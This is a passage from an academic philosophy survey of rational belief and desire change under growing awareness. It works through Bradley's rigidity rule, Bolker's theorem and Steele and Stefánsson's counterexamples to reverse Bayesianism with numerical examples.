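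We could restrict the agent to coherent acts, but then her choices would reveal much less. Every coherent act yields cleared land in the state where both methods work and infested land in the state where both fail. The conservationist's choices could show that her credences in the other two states are in the proportion 0.54 to 0.04, but they would not depend on whether her credences in the both-work and both-fail states are 0.36 and 0.06 or something else. Schipper also considers allowing incoherent acts. People do sign contracts with inconsistent terms, and sometimes end up in court over them. But he finds none of the remedies satisfactory. He does reject the more extreme claim, which he attributes to an earlier paper by Chambers and Hayashi, that we can observe only one choice in the case of two acts and two consequences, because the four coherent acts allow six comparisons.

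Schipper later argues that Chambers and Hayashi's criticism applies to how Karni and Vierø construct their states, not to reverse Bayesianism. This seems right about the rule. Keeping the old ratios makes sense for any set of possibilities, whether or not they are lists of what each act would do, and Dietrich (2018) derives a rule of proportional change in a framework that has Savage's theorem as a special case. But the criticism does weaken the claim that we could find the rule in people's choices, because in Karni and Vierø's model the evidence for it would have to come largely from bets that nobody could settle.

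## Bradley's rule for extending probabilities and desirabilities to more propositions

Bradley arrives at the same rule for credences as Karni and Vierø. They derive it from assumptions about choice, whereas he asks what reasons an agent has for her attitudes and whether a new possibility affects those reasons. People have reasons for their desires as well as their beliefs, so his approach can cover both.

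### Three principles and a horse race

Bradley imagines that you are estimating the chances of the two horses in a race, Speedy and Steady. You have gathered a good deal of information about them, and you are unaware that a race can have more than two entrants. At the last minute someone tells you about a third horse, of which you know nothing. Bradley applies three principles to your credences:

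- Success: the possibilities you recognise should now include the third horse running and winning.
- Consistency: your new credences should be consistent.
- Conservatism: if what you learn gives you no reason to revise some part of your credences, you should not revise it.

Suppose you had credences of 0.6 in Speedy and 0.4 in Steady, and you now give the third horse 0.25. Success and Consistency allow you to divide the remaining 0.75 between Speedy and Steady however you like. Bradley settles the division by combining Conservatism with the premise that merely learning of a new possibility does not change the balance of reasons for and against the old ones. Your evidence about Speedy and Steady still favours Speedy by three to two, so your new credences should be 0.45 and 0.3.

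Conservatism is close to a truism, since it only rules out changing your mind for no reason. The premise is much easier to doubt, and Bradley accepts that it fails if the horses' performance depends on how many are running. If Speedy runs badly in a crowd, learning of a third horse gives you evidence against her as well as a new possibility. Bradley would treat this case as awareness growth combined with new information, and he models any later inference as a separate step.

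In *Changing Your Mind*, Bradley (2017) distinguishes several kinds of attitude change, including extension to new propositions. People also revise their opinions, form opinions where they had none, withdraw opinions when the evidence for them turns out to be unreliable, and suspend judgement when experts disagree. He thinks classical Bayesian models can fully handle only revision, because they assume an agent who already has an opinion about everything.

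For refinement, Bradley holds that discovering a new distinction gives you no reason to change your attitudes to the coarser propositions you already had. For expansion, he says that you should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences" (quoted in Mahtani 2020, *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*). For credences, this agrees with Karni and Vierø's results, in which an old proposition keeps its probability when it divides and old possibilities keep their relative odds when new ones appear.

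Bradley also states the rule in terms of conditional probabilities. The agent's new credences, given the old domain, should equal her old unconditional credences. He calls the new probability function a "rigid extension" of the old one, and Steele and Stefánsson call the rule Awareness Rigidity:

P+(A | T*) = P(A) for every old proposition A.

To apply the rule, we must know which new proposition corresponds to each old one, and Mahtani objects that the rule gives conflicting instructions when we don't. In what follows, an old proposition keeps the meaning it had for the agent before her awareness grew. If she had thought only of thrillers and comedies, for example, "a French film" still means a French thriller or a French comedy. Every old proposition therefore implies T*.

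### The rule for desires

We can reconstruct the corresponding rule for desirabilities from Bradley's principle and his definition of conditional desirability, V(B | A) = V(A & B) − V(A). The belief rule sets the new probabilities given T* equal to the old probabilities. If the agent should conserve her preferences in the same way, her new desirabilities given T* should equal her old desirabilities:

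V+(A | T*) = V(A) for every old proposition A.

By the definition, V+(A | T*) = V+(A & T*) − V+(T*). Since A implies T*, "A & T*" is the same proposition as A. Therefore

V+(A) = V(A) + V+(T*).

The desirability of every old proposition changes by the same amount, which is the new desirability of T*. This also preserves conditional desirabilities among the old propositions, because the added amount cancels when we subtract V+(A) from V+(A & B).

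After a refinement, T* is still the tautology, so V+(T*) = 0 and the rule reduces to V+(A) = V(A). This limits the values that the agent can give to the finer propositions. If A divides into A₁ and A₂, then

V(A) = V+(A₁) × P+(A₁ | A) + V+(A₂) × P+(A₂ | A).

Suppose a thriller has a desirability of 4 for a filmgoer, who then starts to think about how difficult the dialogue might be and has a credence of ¾ that a thriller's dialogue would be easy. Values of 6 for an easy thriller and −2 for a difficult one satisfy the rule, since ¾ × 6 + ¼ × (−2) = 4. Values of 4 and −4 do not, because their weighted average is 2. A filmgoer who had always pictured an easy thriller, and is dismayed to think of a difficult one, might well want the second pair. Some philosophers think that refinement can reasonably change values in this way.

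After an expansion, T* no longer covers every possibility, and its desirability depends on what the agent thinks of the new ones. Let N be the proposition that one of the new possibilities obtains, let n be its probability, and let d be the difference between its desirability and that of T*. The desirabilities of T* and N, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero:

(1 − n) × V+(T*) + n × (V+(T*) + d) = 0, and therefore V+(T*) = −nd.

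So the old propositions lose value if the new possibility is better than the old prospects were on average, and gain value if it is worse. The size of the change is the probability of the new possibility multiplied by how much better or worse it is.

For example, a filmgoer might know only of thrillers and comedies, with credences of 1/3 and 2/3 and desirabilities of 4 and −2. The filmgoer then becomes aware of dramas, gives them a credence of 1/4, and likes them as much as thrillers. A drama is therefore 4 better than the old prospects as a whole, so V+(T*) = −1/4 × 4 = −1.

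| | Credence before | Desirability before | Credence after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thriller** | 1/3 | 4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| **Comedy** | 2/3 | −2 | 1/2 | −3 |
| **Drama** | none | none | 1/4 | 3 |
| **Thriller or comedy (T*)** | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | −1 |

The new desirabilities average to zero, as they should: ¼ × 3 + ½ × (−3) + ¼ × 3 = 0. A thriller is still better than a comedy by 6. The desirability of each has fallen by one point because desirability is measured relative to the filmgoer's overall prospects, which have improved. The filmgoer would once have learned nothing from hearing that the film was a thriller or a comedy, but now this would be slightly bad news because it would rule out a drama.

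A change like this can turn bad news into good news. Suppose the filmgoer dreads dramas, so that d = −12. Then V+(T*) = 3, a thriller is worth 7, and a comedy is worth 1. The filmgoer likes comedies no more than before, but would now be glad to hear that the film is a comedy.

The rule does not preserve the ranking of the agent's options in the same way. Assuming the result is one she originally had in mind, the conservationist still prefers releasing the moth to uprooting, and by as much as before. But she cannot choose whether the moth spares the native plants, so a serious enough danger to them can still make her prefer uprooting overall.

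Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, had already used a similar idea for a fixed set of propositions, modelling how a change in belief alters preferences while conditional preferences stay the same. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Bradley's Bayesian model with one by Sven Ove Hansson, and objects that Bradley's is unrealistic and leaves out an important mechanism by which preferences change. The extension rule is open to a similar complaint, because it allows the filmgoer only one response to dramas, a uniform shift in the value of everything else. The filmgoer would break the rule if thinking of dramas made comedies seem trivial but left thrillers seeming as good as ever. Bradley could say that this person's preferences have also changed in a way that is separate from becoming aware of dramas, but we would need some way to tell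 when that has happened.

### Why keeping the old ranking is not enough

The derivation assumed that conserving preferences means conserving differences in desirability. An agent could instead conserve only its ranking of the old propositions. This would still fix the odds between old possibilities in Karni and Vierø's framework, because their agent also ranks a large set of bets, but it does not in Jeffrey and Bolker's framework.

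Suppose you think that Speedy and Steady are equally likely to win, and you want Speedy to win. The desirability of a win is 1 for Speedy and −1 for Steady. Now replace P and V with

P′ = P × (1 + V/2) and V′ = V / (1 + V/2).

The probability that Speedy wins becomes ½ × 1.5 = ¾, and that of Steady winning becomes ½ × 0.5 = ¼, so your odds on Speedy go from 1:1 to 3:1. The desirabilities become 1/1.5 = ⅔ and −1/0.5 = −2, and their probability-weighted average is still zero. All your preferences stay the same, including those about finer propositions such as "Speedy wins in the rain", as long as no proposition in your algebra originally had a desirability of −2 or lower.

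The averaging formula implies that the product P × V adds up across mutually exclusive propositions. P′ equals P plus half of P × V, so it adds up too, and its total is 1 because the tautology has a desirability of zero. P′ × V′ equals P × V, so the new desirabilities obey the averaging formula with the new probabilities. V′ increases whenever V does, so the order of the propositions stays the same.

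Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 that this is the only kind of freedom there is. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, give the theorem as follows. The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all the propositions in a complete, atomless algebra, except for the contradiction. (In an atomless algebra, every proposition apart from the contradiction divides into finer ones. Completeness of an algebra means that it contains the disjunction of any set of its propositions, even an infinite one.) The ranking is continuous, and it satisfies two further conditions:

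- Averaging: if A and B are mutually exclusive and A is better than B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them. If they are equally good, "A or B" is exactly as good as either.
- Impartiality: let A, B and C be mutually exclusive, with A and B equally good and C better or worse than they are. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then "A or D" is as good as "B or D" for every D that excludes both A and B.

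The value of "A or C" depends on how likely A is compared with C, so if replacing A with an equally good B doesn't change that value, A and B must be equally likely. Impartiality requires this test for equal probability to give the same answer whichever C is used. Mongin and Baccelli see no justification for Impartiality except that it is needed to derive probabilities, and they report that Bolker and Jeffrey acknowledged this defect.

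From these assumptions, Bolker derives a probability function P and a desirability function V that fit the agent's preferences and obey the averaging formula. With the desirability of the tautology set to zero, another pair P′ and V′ fits the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a > 0 and c such that, for every proposition A,

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + 1) and V′(A) = aV(A) / (cV(A) + 1),

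where cV(A) + 1 is always positive. The number a only changes the unit of desirability. The example of Speedy and Steady has a = 1 and c = ½.

If the agent values two old propositions equally, cV + 1 is the same for both, so their odds cannot change while her ranking stays the same. Her preferences therefore do fix the odds between equally desirable propositions, such as the victories of two horses she cares nothing about. If she keeps her ranking and her odds on even one pair of old propositions that she values differently, then c = 0 and she must keep all her old odds.

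But an agent's preferences alone can never show that she broke the rule, as long as she keeps her old ranking. Suppose that after hearing of the third horse, you rank all the old propositions as before, but your odds between Speedy and Steady, given that one of them wins, are now 3:1. Someone who knew your old preferences could say that your odds were 3:1 all along, because the new numbers fit the old ranking as well as the old numbers did. On this description, you followed Bradley's rule exactly. The rule for credences requires more than keeping the old ranking only if there is some fact about the agent's old credences that her preferences don't reveal.

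### Three ways to fix the probabilities

Bolker also showed that the freedom disappears if desirability is unbounded both above and below. The number cV(A) + 1 must be positive for every proposition A. If propositions can be arbitrarily good, c cannot be negative, and if they can be arbitrarily bad, c cannot be positive, so c = 0. If desirability is bounded, the freedom shrinks as the range grows. For example, if the desirabilities of your propositions range from −10 to 10, then c must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the odds between Speedy and Steady can vary only from about 0.82 to about 1.22. Mongin and Baccelli consider the requirement of unboundedness artificial. They also object that it constrains the numbers that represent the agent's preferences, when it should constrain the preferences themselves.

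The decision theorist James Joyce adds a second ranking of propositions, by how likely the agent thinks they are, to her ranking by how much she wants them. A coherence condition connects the two. If you consider Speedy and Steady equally likely to win, for example, your odds on them can't be 3:1. As in standard expected utility theory, the probabilities are then unique, and only the zero and unit of value are a matter of convention.

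Mongin and Baccelli point out that Joyce's remedy has a philosophical drawback, in that it gives up the main tradition in decision theory of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce accepts this willingly, because he denies that the laws of rational belief rest on the laws of rational desire. For awareness growth, his remedy fits Bradley's wording well, since Bradley asks the agent to conserve relational beliefs as well as preferences. But it requires us to assume that comparative beliefs stay the same, whereas Karni and Vierø could derive this from an axiom about choices.

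Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley conditionals and dynamic choice*, describe conditional operators as Bradley's principal extension of Jeffrey's framework. In ordinary Jeffrey–Bolker theory, you can want the horse Speedy to win, but no single proposition separates the win from what you would get out of it. With conditionals, you can also have attitudes to propositions such as "if Speedy wins, I get the prize, and if Steady wins, I get nothing". These work like Savage's acts because they attach outcomes to states, and your choices between them can show which horse you consider more likely to win.

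Mongin and Baccelli doubt that this is enough to recover Savage's theory. In Bradley's version, the value of an act is the sum, over all states S, of V(S & C) × P(S), where C is the outcome that the act has in S. This formula gives a different result if we replace P and V with another pair that Bolker's theorem allows. So Bradley cannot use it until he has ruled out the alternative pairs, and they think relying on Joyce's theorem to do so would commit him to Joyce's departure from tradition. Bradley replies that he relies mainly on Joyce's theorem in the book but could equally well use a theorem of the traditional kind, which he proved in 2007 for a version of the theory enriched with conditionals.

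### Joyce's objection to Bradley's conditional desirability

Joyce accepts much of Bradley's theory but disagrees with his definition of conditional desirability, which the rule for desires depends on. Bradley uses a relative measure, on which V(B | A) is the difference that B makes when A is true, excluding the value of A itself. So V(A | A) = V(A) − V(A) = 0, which means that nothing is good or bad on the supposition that it is true. Joyce finds this implausible, because we can be glad or sorry about things we take for granted. He prefers an absolute measure, on which the desirability of B given A is the desirability of A and B both being true.

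Joyce also thinks agents need an absolute measure to choose between options. In his example, you can go birding or surfing, and you are not sure whether your friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce thinks you should compare how good your situation is on the supposition that you go birding with how good it is on the supposition that you go surfing. With Bradley's measure, the two options always tie, because the tautology has a desirability of zero on every supposition.

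Bradley answers that the choice does not require such a comparison, because you can compare going birding with going surfing from your present point of view. Here are some invented numbers, with a credence of ¾ that your friend brings binoculars whichever you do.

| | Friend brings binoculars | Friend brings a wetsuit | Desirability of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Birding** | 2 | −2 | ¾ × 2 + ¼ × (−2) = 1 |
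| **Surfing** | −3 | 5 | ¾ × (−3) + ¼ × 5 = −1 |

Birding is better, and every number in the calculation is an ordinary desirability of some combination of events. Bradley's conditional desirabilities instead measure what binoculars add to each kind of day, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for birding and −3 − (−1) = −2 for surfing. Bradley agrees that we can compare numbers like these across suppositions, and that the absolute measure is legitimate too. But he objects to basing the theory on such comparisons, because he doubts that anyone can make them without already having at least rough desirabilities in mind. He also finds it odd that Joyce combines an absolute measure of conditional desirability with the usual conditional probability, which is relative. For example, the probability of getting wet given rain doesn't indicate how likely rain is.

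Bradley's reply about choice seems right, since the table gives Joyce's verdict without using conditional desirabilities. For awareness growth, the choice of measure matters less than it might seem. Suppose we derive the desirability rule again with the absolute measure. The desirability of A given T* is then V+(A), so the rule requires V+(A) = V(A). The thriller stays at 4, the comedy at −2, and T* at 0. If the new tautology also had to be worth 0, a drama would have to be worth 0 whatever the filmgoer thinks of dramas, which is absurd. A defender of the absolute measure can avoid this by letting the tautology's value change. If a drama is worth 4, as much as a thriller, the tautology rises to 1. The differences in desirability between propositions are then the same as in Bradley's version, and only the zero point differs.

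The two measures disagree again if the filmgoer later learns that the cinema never shows dramas. With Bradley's measure, the filmgoer's desirabilities given T* become the unconditional ones, so a thriller returns to 4, a comedy to −2, and T* to 0. This matches the belief rule, by which the credences return to 1/3 and 2/3. But someone who has thought of dramas and then lost the chance to see one might well be disappointed, and Bradley's measure can't represent that disappointment once the loss is certain. On the absolute measure, T* is still one point worse than the filmgoer's earlier prospects. Joyce's intuition about things we take for granted has some force here.

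### Bounded agents and an infinitely fine algebra

Bradley wants a theory for agents with limited time, skills and imagination. Mongin and Baccelli argue that Bolker's theorem is a poor foundation for one, because it requires an atomless algebra, which has no finest level of description. A real filmgoer has no more propositions to consider after a few distinctions, but the theorem needs a ranking of infinitely many. It also rules out the simplest way to get a complete algebra, taking all the sets of some basic possibilities, because each basic possibility would be an atom.

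Savage's theory needs infinitely many states too, but Mongin and Baccelli point out that economists have alternatives to it. Anscombe and Aumann's version, which Karni and Vierø use, works with finitely many states. Other theorists have proved versions of Bolker's theorem for finite algebras, but without a uniqueness result. For example, if the filmgoer distinguishes only thrillers from comedies, there are three propositions to rank: "thriller", "comedy", and "thriller or comedy". If the filmgoer prefers thrillers, Averaging puts "thriller or comedy" in the middle. Any credence in a thriller between 0 and 1 is compatible with that ranking, so the ranking doesn't constrain the odds that reverse Bayesianism is supposed to preserve.

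The algebra causes a further problem for a theory of awareness growth in particular. According to Mongin and Baccelli, any two complete atomless algebras have the same structure. If the filmgoer's algebra has this form both before and after the discovery of dramas, then the growth would appear only in the embedding, which maps each old proposition to the new one that stands for it.

Mongin and Baccelli also object that Averaging requires every proposition except the contradiction to have positive probability. If the filmgoer gave "drama" a credence of zero, "thriller or drama" would be exactly as good as "thriller". But Averaging requires it to be better or worse than "thriller" unless thrillers and dramas are equally good. So the theory cannot represent someone who has thought of dramas and is certain that the film is not one. It also cannot represent a discovery that rules out an old possibility,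 such as the injured athlete's discovery about the painkiller, unless that possibility is removed from the algebra or becomes a contradiction.

Bradley finds the atomless algebra especially awkward when the agent must also rank every proposition in it, and says this is partly why he develops a theory that allows incomplete preferences. In the 2015 draft of his book, he bases this theory on preferences that an agent could coherently extend. On one reading, the filmgoer's few preferences only need to be able to form part of a complete and consistent set, so the filmgoer does not need an opinion about infinitely many propositions.

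An agent with incomplete preferences will usually fit many pairs of probability and desirability functions. In *Revising incomplete attitudes*, Bradley represents such an agent by a set of permissible functions and describes how the set can change. This suits awareness growth, because someone who has only just thought of dramas may have no precise credence in them. Suppose the filmgoer's old credences and desirabilities are precise, and dramas are as good as thrillers, but the filmgoer can say only that the probability of a drama, n, is between 0.1 and 0.4. We can apply the extension rule to each value of n in that range. Since V+(T*) = −4n, the desirability of a thriller is between 2.4 and 3.6, and that of a comedy is between −3.6 and −2.4. For every permissible value of n, however, a thriller is better than a comedy by exactly 6 and half as likely.

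## Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples and the replies

Bradley's argument for reverse Bayesianism depends on the premise that merely learning of a new possibility does not change the balance of reasons for and against the old ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, their article in *Mind*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that it sometimes does. A new idea can count in favour of one old possibility and against another, much as evidence can, and a rational agent should then change the odds between them.

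Steele and Stefánsson grant that the rule may be correct in the settings for which its defenders developed it, but they deny that it holds in general. When Karni and Vierø's agent discovers a new consequence, every new state is incompatible with every old one. The philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn, who defend a similar rule, consider mutually exclusive scientific theories. Bradley's rule for expansion concerns new prospects that are inconsistent with the old ones.

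### The rule for incompatible basic propositions

They state the rule for basic propositions, which are simple claims about the world that contain no "and", "or" or "not". "The film is French" is basic, but "the film is not French" and "the film is a French thriller" aren't. If A and B are incompatible basic propositions of which the agent was already aware, and both had positive probability, then

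P(A) / P(B) = P+(A) / P+(B).

Restricting the rule to basic propositions allows new possibilities to receive credence. If the rule also covered "thriller" and "not a thriller", the ratio between their credences would have to stay the same. Since those credences sum to 1, the credence in a thriller would also stay the same. This would be true of comedies too, so a filmgoer who had thought only of thrillers and comedies would have no credence left for dramas.

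The propositions must also be incompatible. Suppose the filmgoer has a credence of 1/3 that the film is French and 1/2 that it is a thriller, and then gives dramas a credence of 1/4. The credences in a thriller and a comedy fall to 3/8 each. If dramas are as likely to be French as other films are, the credence in a French film stays at 1/3. The ratio of "French" to "thriller" therefore changes from 2:3 to 8:9, although the filmgoer has done nothing wrong. Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Beyond Uncertainty* that an unrestricted rule would fail like this in every expansion unless the agent had only one way of dividing up the possibilities. This filmgoer has two, language and genre, and only the list of genres has grown.

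Steele and Stefánsson use "a French film" in its ordinary sense, so it now covers French dramas as well as French thrillers and comedies. In the statement of Bradley's rule above, an old proposition kept its old extent, so "a French film" still meant a French thriller or a French comedy. Steele and Stefánsson's first two cases depend on using the ordinary sense.

### Special relativity and the surprise party

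Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered the special theory of relativity, but they could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving or is always about 300,000 kilometres per second. Einstein's theory implies that it is always the same. According to Steele and Stefánsson, becoming aware of the theory and then accepting it changed physicists' relative confidence in the two answers.

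In an example with invented numbers, a physicist who knows only Newton's theory has a credence of 0.9 that the measured speed varies and 0.1 that it is constant. The physicist then hears of special relativity and gives it a credence of 0.2.

| | Newton's theory | Special relativity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The speed varies** | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| **The speed is constant** | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

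The odds on a varying speed have fallen from 9:1 to 18:7. Any positive credence in relativity would lower them, because all of it goes to a constant speed. A defender of the rule might object that physicists accepted relativity because of evidence, and that the evidence changed the odds. But the physicist in the table has not accepted the theory, and considers it a quarter as likely as Newton's.

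In the second case, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends or acquaintances. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely to you, relative to their being warm friends, than it did before.

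Suppose your credences were 0.8 in an affair, 0.15 in a warm friendship and 0.05 in mere acquaintance. You then give a credence of 0.5 to a possibility you hadn't considered, that they are planning a party, and you assume that people who plan a party together are only warm friends. If the old credences all shrink by half to make room, your credence in an affair falls to 0.4 and your credence in a warm friendship rises to 0.075 + 0.5 = 0.575. An affair was more than five times as likely as a warm friendship, and is now less likely.

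Unlike the physicists, you had heard of the idea before and only failed to think of it. Steele and Stefánsson count this as limited awareness too.

### The simple-minded cinema owner

Both of those cases are expansions, but the third is a refinement, and it poses the most serious problem for the rule. You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy when you realise that the dialogue could be easy or difficult. You know that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you think the dialogue is much more likely to be easy than difficult. You also associate easy dialogue with thrillers, so you become more confident than before that the film is a thriller.

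Suppose you began with a credence of 0.5 in each genre. You now have a credence of 0.8 that the dialogue is easy. You think a film with easy dialogue has a 70 percent chance of being a thriller, and a film with difficult dialogue a 20 percent chance.

| | Thriller | Comedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy dialogue** | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| **Difficult dialogue** | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

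The odds on a thriller have gone from 1:1 to 3:2. Reverse Bayesianism requires them to stay at 1:1, but these opinions about the owner and about thrillers make that impossible. Your credence in a thriller with easy dialogue is already 0.56, which is more than the rule allows for all thrillers combined. To obey the rule, you would have to be less confident that the owner chose a film with easy dialogue, or less confident that such films are thrillers. You may have good grounds for both opinions, whereas you set your even odds on the genre before you had thought about dialogue.

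### Awareness Rigidity under refinement and expansion

A defender could give up the rule about ratios and keep only the principle of conservative change behind it. Steele and Stefánsson formulate this principle as Awareness Rigidity, P+(A | T*) = P(A), where T* is the old tautology. Of the propositions that covered every possibility before the growth, T* is the one that covers the fewest possibilities now. When the filmgoer becomes aware of dramas, "French or German" still covers everything, but "thriller or comedy" doesn't, so T* is "thriller or comedy".

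If a refinement divides every old possibility, T* still covers everything. Conditioning on it makes no difference, so Awareness Rigidity requires P+(A) = P(A) for every old proposition A. The old ratios then stay the same too, which means Awareness Rigidity entails reverse Bayesianism. The cinema owner case is therefore a counterexample to both.

After an expansion, an old proposition can gain probability from the new possibilities. Let N be the proposition that one of them obtains. Then

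P+(A) = P+(A | T*) × P+(T*) + P+(A & N) = P(A) × P+(T*) + P+(A & N),

where the second step uses Awareness Rigidity. The first term keeps the old ratios, but the second may not. The physicist obeys Awareness Rigidity, because the credence in a varying speed given Newton's theory is still 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9. The physicist breaks reverse Bayesianism only because the new theory adds 0.2 to one answer and nothing to the other. So Awareness Rigidity does not entail reverse Bayesianism here, and Steele and Stefánsson agree that it seems to identify exactly what should stay constant in this example.

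But they don't endorse it for expansions in general. They suspect that a discovery could sometimes unsettle an agent's old opinions so much that even the credences conditional on T* should change, but leave open whether this could be rational. The injured athlete in Karni and Vierø's generalisation with Valenzuela-Stookey might be an example. Once he discovers that the painkiller is addictive, he thinks taking it can't get him back next month, even assuming that one of the outcomes he originally had in mind will occur. But he has also learned something about what the drug does, so a defender could attribute the change to that information.

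It isn't always clear whether awareness has grown by expansion or by refinement. Steele and Stefánsson treat the surprise party as an expansion, which lets you keep your old credences conditional on there being no party. If you had never asked whether your partner and friend were planning something, thinking of the party would be a refinement, and Awareness Rigidity would require you to believe in the affair as firmly as before. But your suspicions should hardly depend on whether you had tacitly assumed that there was no party or had merely not considered it.

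### Why Steele and Stefánsson think no credence is safe

Steele and Stefánsson think that in awareness growth, unlike in conditionalisation, the credences that an experience affects directly cannot be cleanly separated from the rest. They use a formal model to explain why.

Many philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and assume that the possible worlds are the same for everyone. Steele and Stefánsson instead construct an agent's possibilities from the agent's own basic propositions. Each possibility is a truth function that assigns "true" or "false" to every basic proposition. With four basic propositions ("French", "German", "thriller" and "comedy"), there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. The filmgoer rejects 12 of them, including those on which the film is both French and German, because a film must have exactly one language and one genre. The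 remaining four correspond to the four cells of the original table.

When the filmgoer thinks of easy and difficult dialogue, there are six basic propositions and 2⁶ = 64 truth functions, of which the filmgoer accepts eight. Each of the eight assigns truth values to six propositions, whereas the old functions assigned them to four, so strictly speaking no old possibility remains. The same happens when the filmgoer thinks of dramas, since every function must now assign a truth value to the proposition that the film is a drama. A proposition such as "thriller" stays the same, but it holds in an entirely new set of possibilities, and its relations to other propositions may have changed. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no clear line between the credences that the growth affects and those it doesn't, and so no general notion of conservative change.

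The model supports this conclusion less strongly than the cases do. We can match the new possibilities to the old ones by ignoring the new basic propositions. "French thriller with easy dialogue" then becomes "French thriller", and each of the eight new possibilities corresponds to one of the old four. A French drama becomes a French film that is neither a thriller nor a comedy, which the filmgoer had rejected, so we can tell that it lies outside T*. A conservative rule can therefore still use the old structure. The model also replaces every possibility in cases where reverse Bayesianism seems right, as when the filmgoer thinks of dramas and keeps the same odds on French and German, so replacing the possibilities can't be enough to justify new odds. Steele and Stefánsson hesitate to read too much into a formal representation. The model shows how an agent's opinions could all change at once,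 but the cinema owner case gives a better reason to think that they sometimes should.

The model allows an agent to have a catch-all proposition ("something I have not thought of") but does not require one, because Steele and Stefánsson are not convinced that a rational agent must have one.

### When the old ratios still hold

Reverse Bayesianism often gives the right answer, and Steele and Stefánsson want to explain when. They suggest that it holds for two propositions if the growth in awareness is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison between them. For example, someone deciding whether to rent or buy a flat may have credences about whether the new neighbours would be noisy or quiet. Realising later that the landlord might sell the rented flat gives this person no evidence about the neighbours.

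In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they give a formal definition for pure expansions and pure refinements. Let D be the disjunction of all the new basic propositions. The growth is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B if either

- P+(A | D) = P+(B | D) = 0, or
- P+(A | D) / P+(B | D) = P(A) / P(B).

The growth may still be relevant to each proposition separately. If it lowered the probabilities of both A and B by a tenth, it would not favour either over the other.

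They then prove that if the growth is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B, and Awareness Rigidity holds for those two propositions, the old ratio stays the same. For expansions, this follows from the equation above, because the new possibilities either add nothing to A and B or add to them in the old ratio. The equation also shows that, given Awareness Rigidity, the ratio stays the same only if the growth is evidentially irrelevant. In the relativity case, the new theory contributes to the two answers in the ratio 0:0.2, whereas the old ratio was 9:1.

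For the cinema owner, D is "the dialogue is easy or difficult". Because D is certain, conditioning on it changes nothing, and the second clause reduces to P+(A) / P+(B) = P(A) / P(B), which is reverse Bayesianism itself. The definition therefore can't explain why the ratio stays the same in a refinement that divides every possibility. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that Awareness Rigidity already entails evidential irrelevance in this case, and they don't present their restricted rule as a substantive norm. They revised the rule in response to Mahtani, who argues in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* that no plausible restriction will give the right results.

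A further difficulty also affects expansions. The definition measures relevance by the agent's own new credences. Suppose the filmgoer thinks of dramas and, for no reason, decides that they are always French. The growth then counts as relevant to French versus German, and the filmgoer may change the odds. Steele and Stefánsson can reply that ordinary Bayesianism is equally permissive about what counts as evidence for what. They also cite the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, who held that even conditionalisation applies only when the agent judges that the relevant conditional credences should stay fixed. But a Bayesian agent had those conditional credences before the evidence arrived, so we can check the agent's response against them, whereas the filmgoer had no earlier opinion about dramas to check against.

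### Have the old propositions changed?

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can reply that the cases compare different propositions. Before Einstein, the sentence "the speed of light is constant" meant that it was constant in one of the ways physicists could then conceive of. Afterwards the sentence also covered relativistic ways, so it expressed a new proposition with the same wording. The odds between the original propositions are still 0.72 to 0.08, as the rule requires.

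Steele and Stefánsson call this reply ad hoc and say it makes the rule much less interesting. If we want to represent how things look to the physicist, we should accept that the physicist is asking the same question about light before and after awareness grows. The reply is more coherent than that suggests, since it amounts to replacing reverse Bayesianism with Awareness Rigidity, and Bradley's own formulation of his rule already does this. But a physicist who has to predict a measurement needs a credence in the speed of light being constant in any way at all, and the rule no longer constrains that credence until the physicist has decided how likely relativity is and what it implies about light.

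The reply does not answer the cinema owner example. Every thriller with easy or difficult dialogue was already a thriller, so "thriller" has not gained any possibilities that the filmgoer could set aside. A defender of the rule could insist that the old proposition corresponds to only some of the finer propositions, perhaps to thrillers with easy dialogue. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, considers and rejects this move because it treats an obvious refinement as an expansion only to save the rule.

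### Is the agent only correcting a mistake?

Another reply is that you should have expected a thriller all along, because you knew the owner was simple-minded and you associated simple films with thrillers. On this view, your original even odds came from sloppy reasoning, and a theory of rational awareness growth need not account for people who correct their mistakes.

Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had most of what you needed for the inference, but you had not considered that a film's language could make it easy or difficult. Without that thought you could not connect the owner's taste with the genre. In their book they add that calling your earlier opinions flawed does not defend the rule. You discovered the flaw by becoming more aware, and it would be strange to require you to keep odds that you have just learned were badly founded. The surprise party has the opposite effect, since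 it shows that you had less evidence for the affair than you thought.

This answer seems right about what you should believe now. It is less convincing about what you failed to do before, because the example doesn't specify whether you had already noticed that some films are simple. If you had, you were careless, since you could have made the inference without thinking about language at all, but otherwise you were not.

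Romanovskiy offers two refinements in which the agent is less open to this charge. Jill, a quiz contestant, must say in which historical period Offa of Mercia ruled. She knows only roughly how long each period was. She estimates 750 years for antiquity, 650 for the Middle Ages, 400 for the early modern period and 200 for the modern period, and sets her credences in proportion. She phones a historian, who doesn't know the answer but mentions that historians divide the Middle Ages into early, high and late. Jill infers that the Middle Ages must have started earlier than she thought, perhaps in 500.

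| | Antiquity | Middle Ages | Early modern | Modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the call** | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
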